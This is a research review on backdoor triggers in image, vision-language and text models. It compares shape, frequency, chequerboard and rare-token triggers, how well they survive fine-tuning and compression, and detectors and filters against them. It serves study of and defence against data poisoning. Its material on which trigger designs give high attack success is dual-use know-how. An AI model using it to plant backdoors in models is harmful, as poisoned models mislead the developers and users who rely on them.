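When choosing a category, the models had an average shape bias of 61.6%, ranging from 52.9% to 73.8%. When describing images, they averaged 63.9%. Both averages fall between the 22% of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and the 96% of humans. On average, almost four in ten of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture followed the texture.

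The three models whose confidence the researchers could examine seem to rely on one cue in each picture and disregard the other. They placed nearly all their confidence in a single answer, and in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second choice failed to match the other cue in 70.7% of cases. A shape bias of about 60% therefore does not mean that a model gives the outline slightly more weight in every picture.

Gavrikov and colleagues also argue that language changes how the models use visual cues. Shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt. The evidence that adding a language model makes vision more shape-based is weaker. Of 11 vision-language models, four showed a statistically significant difference in shape bias from their own image encoders, with two more shape-biased and two less.

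Later tests also mostly show that training on images and text together favours shape. Kim and colleagues found no clear bias across three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, with the old pictures, but found a shape bias in all three with the new ones. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with guidance from language shifted markedly from texture towards shape. It is therefore reasonable to say that vision-language models have a moderate shape bias that varies with the model, the prompt and the test.

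### From object outlines to triggers

A drawn object's simple outline can survive a change of style, but this has little bearing on the OpenFlamingo tests. Liang and colleagues evidently restyled the training pictures before adding the triggers, then added the same triggers to ordinary photographs. Only the picture around a pasted patch changed between the two domains, so the patch's outline was no more stable than its colour or texture.

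The standard patch, a square, also has a simple outline, but it almost stopped working after the change of style. Blended has no compact outline, yet it transferred best. The strongest argument that shape helps the oval is that the oval is partly transparent. Its colour changes with the picture underneath while its edge keeps the same form, so a model that had learned the edge might recognise it more reliably. Nobody has shown that OpenFlamingo learned the edge.

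Recognising objects is also very different from detecting added marks, and the cue-conflict test measures only the first. In the test, a model uses either the outline or the surface to name an object that takes up much of the picture, and both cues are familiar from its training. A trigger is a small addition unrelated to the rest of the scene, and the backdoor activates only if the model responds to the trigger instead of the scene.

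A strong shape bias could weaken a small trigger. If a model relies on the overall outline of a horse, it may keep classifying the image as a horse whatever appears in the corner. A small mark more closely resembles the local shape that Burgert and colleagues describe, but it was older convolutional networks that relied heavily on local shape. In the same study, models trained on images and text were the most similar to humans, who were much less affected when local shape was disrupted.

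Tartaglini and colleagues found a stronger shape bias when they made objects smaller. But each object stood alone on a white background, whereas a trigger in an ordinary scene competes with everything else in the image.

The BLIP-2 results are also a problem for the argument. InstructBLIP, which its developers built from BLIP-2, favoured shape in tests by Gavrikov and colleagues. If a preference for shape were enough for a trigger to transfer, the oval should have worked on BLIP-2. It transferred poorly, perhaps because of the model's limited tuning.

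### Experiments on a trigger's shape

The oval differs from the standard patch in colour, size, blending and position as well as shape, and Liang and colleagues did not test a version that changed only the shape. Abad and colleagues did not vary the outline of their patches either.

The closest test is in *TrojanZoo*, which compared nine-pixel triggers arranged as a regular block with ones scattered at random. Scattering the pixels raised the attack success rate of BadNets from 72.4% to 97.6%. Two other attacks improved by 7.0 and 13.5 points, while two that had reached 100% with the block fell to 97.6% and 94.5%. A trigger evidently does not need a compact outline to work.

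*TrojanZoo* suggests that scattering the pixels helps because it gives an attack more possible patterns to search. That can't explain the result for BadNets, which doesn't optimise its trigger. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the scattered pixels sit in different places from the block and spread over a wider area. It doesn't test a change of style either.

Other experiments keep the object fixed and change its colour. *Color Matters* (2026) studied federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The triggers were face masks and sunglasses, and the attack made a classifier confuse black and blond hair. When the target label was blond hair, changing the mask from black to white raised the attack success rate from 84.70% to 91.70%. When the target label was black hair, the same change lowered the rate from 99.90%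 to 91.30%.

In each case, the better colour was the one closer to the target hair colour. This may be why the result differs from that of *BadDet+*, where the colour of a square barely mattered. The hair classifier uses colour, and a white mask is similar in colour to blond hair. The colour of a small square is less useful for recognising a road sign. Colour can therefore matter when the outline stays the same, but how much depends on the task.

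There is also evidence that models learn something less specific than one exact shape. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a method for detecting backdoors, found that poisoned models respond to triggers of different sizes and textures. *GARD* (2026), a defence, examined a backdoored version of CLIP whose trigger was a small patch in the bottom-right corner. It optimised a substitute patch, twice as wide, in the centre of the image. With this patch, the attacker's target had the largest average rise in probability of the 1,000 possible classes.

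But an optimised substitute may activate the backdoor through its colours or texture, so these results don't show that the models had learned an outline. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) defines a trigger's "appearance" as its shape and pixel values, and finds the exact relationship between appearance and attack success hard to describe.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a trigger's shape on transfer. Such an experiment would vary outline, colour and texture separately, for example by comparing ovals, squares and irregular blobs, each in several colours and with a plain or patterned surface. Every trigger would have the same area and position and would change the pixels by the same total amount, because a larger change can make any trigger easier to learn.

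Researchers could train several architectures on poisoned images in one style, then measure the attack success rate in that style and in others. Testing the original style would distinguish triggers that transfer poorly from triggers the model never learned. Repeating the training runs would show how much of the difference between two trigger outlines was due to chance.

Researchers could also adapt the cue-conflict test to triggers. After training a model with a plain yellow oval as the trigger, they would test it with a blue oval and a yellow square. If the blue oval worked on 700 of 900 pictures and the yellow square on only 90, the model would have learned mainly the outline. The reverse result would mean it had learned mainly the colour.

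To test whether shape bias explains transfer, the researchers could poison two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary photographs and one on the repainted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. If it does, a clear outline should help a trigger transfer more in the second network. But that network has also seen thousands of styles, which might make any trigger transfer better. A third network, made more shape-biased with the crops, blur and colour changes that Hermann and colleagues used, would help separate the two explanations.

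## Low-frequency triggers

A low-frequency trigger is a pattern that changes gradually across an image, such as a faint glow that fades across the picture or a tint that gets stronger towards one side. It has no sharp edges, where brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, as it does at an object's outline. Liang and colleagues listed low-frequency components alongside simple patches as effective patterns. Researchers give three main reasons why smooth patterns should keep working: they survive image processing, neural networks learn low frequencies first, and low-frequency adversarial perturbations transfer between models.

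### Spatial frequency in a row of eight pixels

Spatial frequency describes how quickly pixel values change across an image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures it by rewriting the image as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. For a row of eight pixels, x₀ to x₇, it produces eight coefficients:

X_k = c_k · Σ x_n · cos(π(2n + 1)k / 16)

The sum runs over the eight pixels, c₀ is √(1/8), and every other c_k is 1/2. X₀ depends only on the average brightness. X₁ measures the strength of a wave that changes sign once along the row, and X₇ measures the strength of a wave that changes sign from each pixel to the next.

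Suppose two rows of values each average 100. One is a smooth ramp: 65, 75, 85, 95, 105, 115, 125, 135. The other alternates between 120 and 80.

| Coefficient | Smooth ramp | Alternating row |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ (average) | 282.8 | 282.8 |
| X₁ (slowest wave) | −64.4 | 10.2 |
| X₃ | −6.7 | 12.0 |
| X₅ | −2.0 | 18.0 |
| X₇ (fastest wave) | −0.5 | 51.3 |

The remaining coefficients are 0 in both rows. Squaring the coefficients shows how much of a row's variation each wave accounts for. The slowest wave accounts for 98.8% of the variation in the ramp but 3% in the alternating row, where the fastest wave accounts for 82%.

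In a full image, the waves run both across and down. Photographs mostly resemble the ramp, because colours tend to change gradually and sharp edges cover few pixels. A small patch has a larger share of high frequencies. For example, brightening only the fourth pixel of a uniformly bright row puts 57% of the change, measured by squared coefficients, in the four highest frequencies.

### High-frequency traces of known triggers

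*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) applied the DCT to eight known triggers. These included the white BadNets square, a cartoon blended into the whole picture, and perturbations too faint for people to notice. All eight left strong high-frequency traces that clean images did not have.

The high-frequency traces have several causes. Pasting a small patch into a picture adds the patch's high frequencies to the picture's own. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Image generators, which one attack used to add facial features as triggers, leave traces when they enlarge a small internal image to full size.

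The researchers then trained a detector on the DCTs of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blending. The training data included none of the attackers' triggers, but the detector found 98.5% of triggered images on average. A similar detector that used pixels found only 1.4% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.5% for the DCT version.

The detector was less useful on a new dataset. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The last column can be calculated from the published accuracies because half of the test images were clean.

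| Detector's training data | Test data | BadNets images found | Blended images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 96.3% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6% | 99.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.6% | 96.2% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then a few GTSRB images | GTSRB | 96.0% | 45.7% | About 17% |

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 still caught nearly every trigger on traffic signs, but also flagged most of the clean signs. Tuning it on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced the false alarms but made it miss more than half of the blended images.

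When poison is rare, most flagged images can be clean even if the false-alarm rate is low. In the yellow-square example, 50 of the 10,000 photographs are poisoned. If the detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates as it did for BadNets on CIFAR-10, it would find about 45 of them and flag about 229 clean photographs, so only about one in six flagged photographs would be poisoned.

These traces are also evidence against explaining the transfer of patches and smooth patterns by their frequency. The two kinds of trigger sit towards opposite ends of the spectrum, so they don't have low frequency in common. Low frequency also doesn't predict the OpenFlamingo results. Blended transferred best even though blending leaves high-frequency traces, and the LowFrequency trigger scored 0.73 under Expressionism but 0.01 under Realism.

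Smoothing an existing trigger does not make it more effective. Zeng and colleagues used a low-pass filter to remove the high frequencies from patches and natural images, then used the results as triggers on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate over five such triggers was 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% without poison to 76.29%. Filtering also reduces a pattern's amplitude, so some of this weakness may come from the triggers being fainter rather than smoother.

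Zeng and colleagues optimised a smooth trigger against a trained network, and it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 95% after one pass through the training data. They suggest that its features are easier for a network to pick up. But they had searched for a pattern that already pushed clean images towards one label, so the network had less to learn from the poison, and smoothness alone can't be assumed to explain the result.

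Smooth triggers can still help defenders. After training on the optimised pattern, the detector found 89.37% of images with unseen filtered triggers. It did not generalise in this way when trained on a simple filtered trigger.

### Compression, blurring and resizing

Photographs often go through several kinds of processing before they reach a model. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that low-frequency components withstand compression and filtering better than higher-frequency ones.

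The eight-pixel rows show why. If a program halves the width of an image by averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels, the ramp becomes 70, 90, 110, 130, which is still a ramp. The alternating row becomes 100, 100, 100, 100, so its pattern is gone.

JPEG compression divides each DCT coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are usually larger at high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice errors. With a step of 10 for the slowest wave, the ramp's −64.4 becomes −60 after decoding. With a step of 120 for the fastest wave, the alternating row's 51.3 becomes 0.

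A faint smooth pattern can disappear too. If the ramp were one-fifteenth as strong, its main coefficient would be about −4.3, and the same step of 10 would round it to 0. This may help explain why compression weakened SIG, an attack that adds a sinusoidal wave to the picture, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025). SIG withstood most of the other processing in that study.

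Even if a smooth trigger survives compression, the argument about rounding doesn't show that it will also transfer to another domain, such as from photographs to drawings. A compressed photograph of a horse still has the same horse, background and lighting, while a drawing of a horse may differ in all of these.

### Spectral bias

Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when the higher-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. Randomly perturbing the trained weights also degraded the network's fit to the lower-frequency waves less.

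An experiment with handwritten digits showed a similar order. Researchers added an oscillating error to the correct answers and tracked how the network learned the result. If the error changed slowly between similar inputs, the network learned it early and did worse on new digits. If the error changed quickly, the network learned the correct answers first and the error later. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derived this order mathematically for simple networks and observed it in realistic deep ones.

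"Frequency" has two meanings here. Spatial frequency is how quickly pixel values change across one image. The frequency of a function is how quickly the model's output changes as the whole input changes. A network that learns low-frequency functions first therefore may not learn smooth triggers first.

A detector for the alternating row shows the difference. It multiplies the eight pixels by +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, then adds the results, which gives 160 for the alternating row and −40 for the ramp. The detector responds to the highest spatial frequency, but it is a smooth function because its output rises steadily as the pattern gets stronger. In contrast, a model that changed its answer back and forth as a photograph got brighter would be computing a high-frequency function of overall brightness, which is the lowest spatial frequency.

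Spectral bias seems to favour large triggers more than smooth ones. To learn the backdoor, the model's output has to change from "horse" to "cat" over the distance the trigger moves the image in input space. That change has to be sharp if the trigger is tiny but can be gradual if it is large, whether the trigger is a ramp or an alternating pattern.

The two kinds of frequency may still be related in practice. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it was sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images. This finding leaves open whether a smooth trigger is easier to learn than a sharp one of the same size. Models can also learn high-frequency triggers. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports an average ASR of 98.78% for triggers at middle and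 high frequencies.

### Low-frequency adversarial perturbations

The third argument rests on research on adversarial examples, so it is only indirect evidence about triggers. Some adversarial attacks transferred better after researchers removed high frequencies from the perturbation. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested when this helps. They limited an attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT coefficients and compared these versions with an unrestricted attack. One low-frequency version used only 18.3% of the coefficients.

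The low-frequency attack did better than the other restricted versions, so having fewer patterns to search doesn't fully explain its success. But it significantly outperformed the unrestricted attack only against defended models, which had been adversarially trained and in most cases also had their inputs cleaned up. Limiting the attack to low frequencies didn't improve transfer between undefended models.

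Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences had mostly removed weaknesses outside the low frequencies, and that the low-frequency attack exploited weaknesses that remained in both defended and undefended models. If so, its advantage came from a gap in the defences rather than from a general property of smooth patterns.

The advantage also depended on the attacker's goal. It appeared when any wrong answer counted as success, but when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the low-frequency attack did not transfer successfully to defended models the attacker had no access to. The second case is more relevant to backdoors, which usually aim for one particular output.

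The low-frequency advantage also disappeared on the small images of CIFAR-10. Perturbations generated on a similar model succeeded against an adversarially trained model 38.1% of the time when they used all frequencies and 20.0% of the time when they used only the lowest.

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found further differences between datasets. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was sensitive to noise at both low and high frequencies, while a house-number classifier was sensitive mainly to low-frequency noise. Perturbations also transferred less well between an ordinary model and one trained on blurred images when the blurring was stronger, which suggests that the two models relied on different features.

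### The conflict with density theory

By contrast, the statistical account of rarity implies that fine patterns should make better triggers than low-frequency ones. Its theorem favours directions in which the data vary little, and natural images vary least at high frequencies.

Zeng and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the strength of a frequency f in natural images falls roughly as 1/f². If variance follows this rule, a wave with eight times the frequency has 1/64 of the variance, and so 1/8 of the standard deviation. A trigger of the same length then moves the image eight times as many standard deviations along the higher-frequency wave as along the lower-frequency one.

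Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, turned this reasoning into a trigger. They wanted to maximise δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared length of the trigger in standard deviations, without changing any pixel by more than a set amount. An attacker usually doesn't know Σ, the covariance of the clean images. The researchers therefore replaced its inverse with a simple assumption that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. The problem then becomes:

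maximise λ · Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β · Σ g_i²

g_i is the change to pixel i, scaled between −1 and 1, and λ and β are positive constants. The first sum covers every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and the second covers every pixel.

The squared difference between two neighbours is at most 4, when one is +1 and the other is −1. A chequerboard reaches this limit for every pair and also makes every g_i² equal to 1, so no other pattern can score higher. The chequerboard is the two-dimensional version of the alternating row, and the attacker can write it down directly, without seeing any photographs or training a model.

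On CIFAR-10, the chequerboard had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.72% in a clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of only 0.04%. Models trained without poison gave the attacker's label for at most 5.20% of images with the pattern, so the poisoned examples caused nearly all of the effect.

The trigger also worked across architectures. With the same amount of poison, the ASR was between 89.09% and 98.83% in four convolutional networks, but only 50.23% and 35.77% in two transformers. The transformers were also less accurate on clean images, and the researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small to train them well from scratch. The gap was smaller for pre-trained models in a separate test on larger photographs, where the ASR was 79.21% in a transformer and between 82.13% and 84.51% in two convolutional networks. A trigger can therefore transfer between architectures even at the highest spatial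 frequency.

### Why low variance is not the whole explanation

Yang and colleagues also compared different patterns, using the same limit on pixel changes and the same amount of poison for each. The middle column below follows from each pattern's geometry.

| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs that differ | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine chequerboard | All | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes | Half | 84.01% |
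| Horizontal stripes | Half | 58.44% |
| Coarser chequerboard | About half | 33.93% |
| Random light and dark dots | About half | 4.15% |

The fine chequerboard comes first, as the theory predicts, and the coarser one does much worse. The last four patterns have almost the same score in the researchers' formula, but their attack success rates range from 4% to 84%, so something other than the formula must explain those differences.

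Regular repetition is one possible reason these triggers transfer. In a striped picture, each filter of a convolutional network receives the same arrangement of pixels again and again. With random dots, the arrangement is different almost everywhere. If training crops or shifts the pictures, stripes still look like stripes, but the dots no longer line up with their earlier positions.

Another comparison shows the limits of low variance more clearly. The researchers estimated Σ from the training images, rather than assuming that neighbouring pixels are similar, and searched for the best pattern. The ASR was 10.23% when the search could change colours freely and 93.48% when it could change only brightness. The brightness-only pattern looked like an irregular chequerboard.

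The first search had more freedom, so by the theory's measure it should have found a pattern at least as good. Either the search fitted errors in the estimated covariance, which are likely with so many pixels, or rare colour changes were hard for the network to learn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap by treating choosing a distinctive pattern and the network's ability to learn it as separate questions.

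### Ease of learning against survival

The chequerboard's high frequency makes it distinctive but also easy to remove. The table shows how common kinds of processing affected the default pattern on CIFAR-10. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower values mean stronger compression.

| Processing | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.72% | 94.55% |
| Weak blur | 95.97% | 94.29% |
| Stronger blur | 0.67% | 93.08% |
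| JPEG, quality 95 | 44.77% | 93.86% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.64% | 92.41% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.85% | 89.73% |
| Removing the 16 highest of 1,024 DCT coefficients | 1.18% | 94.72% |

Removing 16 coefficients almost completely stopped the attack. Clean accuracy did not fall, because photographs contain little information at those frequencies. On the larger photographs, removing 16 coefficients still left an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.58%, because 16 coefficients are a much smaller share of a large image. JPEG compression at quality 85 cut the ASR on these photographs to 0.16%.

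Filtering worked better than detecting the trigger. FREAK, a detector designed for high-frequency backdoors, found only 49.05% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 13.86% of the clean ones. The researchers think the chequerboard was too faint to produce the strong signal FREAK needs. Zeng and colleagues' high detection rates may therefore not apply to every high-frequency trigger.

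An attacker faces a trade-off between a fine pattern, which a network can learn from very few poisoned examples, and a coarser one, which usually needs more examples but survives filtering better. This helps reconcile the density theory, which concerns how easily a model learns a pattern that reaches it intact, with the argument for smooth triggers, which concerns whether the pattern reaches the model.

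Neither shows that a smooth trigger will work in a new domain, where low frequencies may be a disadvantage because changes in lighting and overall colour are mostly low-frequency. If the trigger darkens the left side of a picture and a window brightens that side, the two effects partly cancel. The cold, muted colours of the Realism pictures in the OpenFlamingo tests also changed the training data at low frequencies, though Liang and colleagues did not measure how much this interfered with any trigger.

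Vision-language models can also learn triggers made from frequency components. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) poisoned images by mixing in selected frequencies from another picture. When the backdoored models captioned Flickr8k photographs, the ASR was 99.6% on BLIP-2, 99.8% on InstructBLIP and 98.4% on LLaVA. When they answered questions about pictures, it ranged from 79.6% on LLaVA to 99.6% on BLIP-2. But the attacker in this study controlled the training as well as the data. A high ASR for one such trigger also doesn't show that smooth patterns transfer better than sharp ones.

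## Rare words and symbols as text triggers

In text, unlike in images, researchers can count how often a possible trigger occurs, so they can test whether rare triggers work best. Liang and colleagues used rarity to explain why GCG's strings of symbols succeeded on OpenFlamingo, but they didn't measure how often the symbols occur. Researchers who have measured frequency find that rarity often helps but doesn't predict success well on its own.

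### Tokens and embeddings

A language model processes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units. Common words usually have their own token, while unusual words may need several. For example, BERT, a text model from 2018, has a single token for the nonsense word "cf" but splits "uw" into "u" and "w".

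The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT). Later layers combine the embeddings to interpret the text. In the simplest form of training, a token's embedding changes like this:

new embedding = old embedding − η · Σ g_i

The sum covers every occurrence of the token in the current training batch. The gradient g_i measures how changing the embedding at occurrence i would affect the loss, and the learning rate η scales each change to the embedding.

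If the token doesn't occur in the batch, the sum is empty and the embedding stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model three times over on a set of 10,000 film reviews. If "film" occurs 6,000 times in the set, its embedding is adjusted on the basis of 18,000 occurrences. If "cf" never occurs, its embedding doesn't move. (Some models also use the embeddings to predict the next token, and some training methods shrink all weights slightly. In those cases even absent tokens change a little.)

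A rare token could help an attacker at two stages. As with any rare trigger, few clean examples contradict the association between the token and the attacker's chosen output while the model is learning it. The association may also survive if a developer later fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular task), because clean fine-tuning data seldom update a rare token's embedding. Evidence that a model learns a trigger easily doesn't establish that the trigger will survive fine-tuning, or vice versa.

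### Nonsense words after fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave an early demonstration that a backdoor triggered by text can survive fine-tuning. They poisoned BERT's weights and then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a victim would after downloading it. Their triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. They avoided common words, reasoning that these would set off the backdoor by accident and that fine-tuning would overwrite their effect.

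The table shows how often a trigger made the fine-tuned model classify a negative film review as positive. The plain attack trains the model on poisoned examples, while the adapted attack is designed to withstand fine-tuning. The "faster" columns show results with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Data used for poisoning | Plain, standard | Plain, faster | Adapted, standard | Adapted, faster |
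|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same film reviews | 100% | 39.5% | 100% | 63.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 10.3% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 25.5% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 14.7% | 100% | 55.8% |

A model without a backdoor made the same mistake on 4.2% of reviews after standard fine-tuning and 6.3% after faster fine-tuning. The nonsense words still worked as triggers after standard fine-tuning in almost every case. The one failure used the same rare tokens as the successes, so rarity can't explain the difference. Faster fine-tuning weakened every attack, even though it used the same clean reviews.

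When Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used for poisoning, the plain attack's success rate on the film reviews fell to 12.0%, compared with 8.9% for a model without a backdoor. They explain that a rare token's embedding may stay the same while fine-tuning changes the connections that respond to it. In a spam-detection test with a smaller increase in the learning rate, the plain attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time.

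Kurita and colleagues also tried changing only the triggers' embeddings, making them resemble those of words associated with positive reviews. With faster fine-tuning, this succeeded 30.1% to 38.6% of the time, well below the full adapted attack. An embedding can therefore hold part of a backdoor, but much of the effect depends on the layers that process it.

### Ordinary words that also survive

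*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence against a simple rarity rule. Its attack trains the model to replace its usual numerical summary of a text with a fixed list of numbers whenever the trigger is present, rather than linking the trigger to a label. If a developer later trains a classifier on these summaries, the classifier receives the same input for every triggered text and so gives them all the same label, though the attacker can't know in advance which one.

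The backdoors worked after fine-tuning to classify sentiment, abusive language, spam and topics, and to recognise names in text. Shen and colleagues also attacked five other models, including RoBERTa and XLNet, but they backdoored each one separately, so this isn't evidence that the backdoors transfer between architectures.

They measured a trigger's strength by counting how many times they had to insert it to change the model's answer, so a lower number means a stronger trigger. They ran two tests after fine-tuning on 8,000 Amazon reviews, each with nine ordinary words as triggers.

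| First test | Occurrences | Insertions needed | Second test | Occurrences | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 | great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| of | 15,937 | 2.81 | love | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 | best | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| one | 3,959 | 4.13 | bad | 931 | 14.80 |
| had | 2,040 | 2.52 | waste | 536 | 4.32 |
| way | 1,022 | 2.52 | disappointed | 492 | 2.58 |
| going | 512 | 2.69 | one | 3,969 | 4.28 |
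| already | 256 | 3.16 | can | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 | have | 1,483 | 3.07 |

In the first test, "the" was the strongest trigger even though it was by far the most common word. In the second, "bad" needed about seven times as many insertions as "can", even though "can" was more than twice as common. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning for sentiment changes how the model treats sentiment words but leaves its treatment of other words mostly unchanged.

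Frequency seems to matter among the sentiment words, since the more common words needed more insertions in both the positive and the negative group. Clean training may therefore weaken a trigger most when the word is both common and relevant to the task.

Although "the" is a common word, the model evidently learned to respond to an unusually large number of copies of it, which is rare in clean text. The poisoned texts contained several extra copies, and a few ordinary occurrences didn't activate the backdoor. Each trigger also had its own fixed list of output numbers, and a separate test suggested that the choice of list mattered more than the choice of word.

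Shen and colleagues then tested which part of the model held the backdoor. When they replaced the backdoored model's embeddings with clean ones, its output for triggered texts barely changed. When they put the backdoored embeddings into a clean model, the backdoor didn't work. The backdoor was therefore stored in the layers after the embeddings, which fine-tuning on clean data can change even if the data never contains the trigger. Fine-tuning on 512,000 reviews removed the backdoor.

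### Measuring token frequency

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of word frequency more directly in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They poisoned CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, three models that write short descriptions of code. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, containing one word that the researchers could change.

One experiment used 96 words, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training examples, and a separate poisoned dataset for each word. The poisoning rate was the same in every dataset, and the triggers differed only in the word, which always had the same number of letters.

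| Model | Correlation between frequency and attack success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | −0.22 | 5% |
| CodeT5+ | −0.11 (not significant) | 1% |
| PLBART | −0.40 | 16% |

The correlations are negative, so rarer words tended to work better. But frequency explained only a small part of the differences between words, as the squared correlations in the last column show. On CodeT5+, every word succeeded more than 88% of the time, which left little variation to explain.

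The test may understate the effect of frequency because even the most common of the 96 words was fairly rare. By comparison, "return" occurred in 77.35% of the examples. The models could also learn the fixed part of the line, which would make the changing word less important.

Wang and colleagues also tried six Greek letters and emojis that never occurred in the training data. These had an above-average success rate in 17 of 18 experiments and set off the backdoor by accident only twice in total. Both results fit the rarity explanation, although Greek letters and emojis differ from English words in more than frequency.

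Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, compared rare and frequent triggers across languages. They trained three multilingual models to rate how toxic a text was, poisoned the data in one language, and tested the trigger in six. The seven rare triggers occurred fewer than 300 times in the training data, and the six frequent ones occurred roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times. The average attack success rate was 19.27% for the rare triggers and 16.64% for the frequent ones.

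The published results also allow a comparison by model:

| Model | Rare triggers | Frequent triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 23.8% | 20.5% |

Rare triggers had a clear advantage only on Llama and Gemma. The trigger with the highest average over all three models was a frequent word, the German "uhr" ("clock"), at 22.7%. The lowest was a rare one, the Spanish "justicia" ("justice"), at 13.4%. Individual words differed much more than rare and frequent words did as groups.

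The averages are low because they include languages that the researchers hadn't poisoned. With "Google" as the trigger, the ASR in the poisoned language was between 53.8% and 99.8%. In the other languages, it never exceeded 3.2% on Aya, but on Llama it reached 92.8% in German after the researchers poisoned the Portuguese data. Whether a backdoor transfers to another language seems to depend more on the model and the pair of languages than on how rare the trigger is.

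### How the tokenizer changes what is rare

A sequence can be rare as a whole but contain a very common token. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports an example in models that learn to continue DNA sequences. A small version of Evo 2 treats each of DNA's four letters as a token, while GENERator splits the sequence into six-letter tokens.

The researchers tested three triggers. One contained the TATA box, a common sequence that helps cells start reading a gene. Another was a binding site for a protein called CTCF. The third was a nullomer, a short sequence absent from every genome in the training data. Models trained on the poisoned examples learned to follow each trigger with a fixed repetitive sequence.

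Evo 2 learned all three triggers. GENERator learned the CTCF and nullomer triggers but did not learn the TATA trigger at any dose the researchers tried.

GENERator's tokenizer cuts the TATA trigger, ACGCCTATATAT, into ACGCCT and ATATAT. The second block is the third most common of the 4,096 possible blocks and occurs about 31 million times in the training data. Nearly all of those occurrences teach the model to expect something other than the attacker's sequence. Koilakos and colleagues express this competition as:

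ρ = poisoned examples of the trigger / natural occurrences of its last token

| Trigger | ρ | Probability of the attacker's first block after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 0.00087 | 0.002 |
| CTCF site | 0.00446 | 0.999 |
| Nullomer | 0.00394 | 0.998 |

The researchers had removed the pair ACGCCT–ATATAT from the clean data, so no clean example contradicted the full trigger. The poison still failed, apparently because the model based its prediction mainly on ATATAT. In an unpoisoned model, replacing ATATAT alone changed the predictions 2.8 times as much as replacing ACGCCT alone. Rarity here depends on the tokens the tokenizer produces, not on the biological motif.

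The values of ρ differ only about fivefold. The paper describes the final tokens of the other two triggers as "three orders of magnitude" rarer, but that figure refers to their rank in the list of blocks, not their frequency.

The replacement test also used a model that had not been trained to treat the pair ACGCCT–ATATAT as special. A poisoned model can learn to respond only to a combination of tokens. Shen and colleagues found that "uw" activated a backdoor only when "u" and "w" appeared together, and that inserting "u" alone never worked, however often they repeated it.

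Evo 2 is further evidence that a trigger doesn't need a rare token. Each of its tokens is one of four letters, so every token is very common. It still learned all three triggers, so it must have recognised longer runs of letters. A trigger's success seems to depend on the rarity of the part of the input the model uses to make its prediction, which may be one token or many. Evo 2 and GENERator also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

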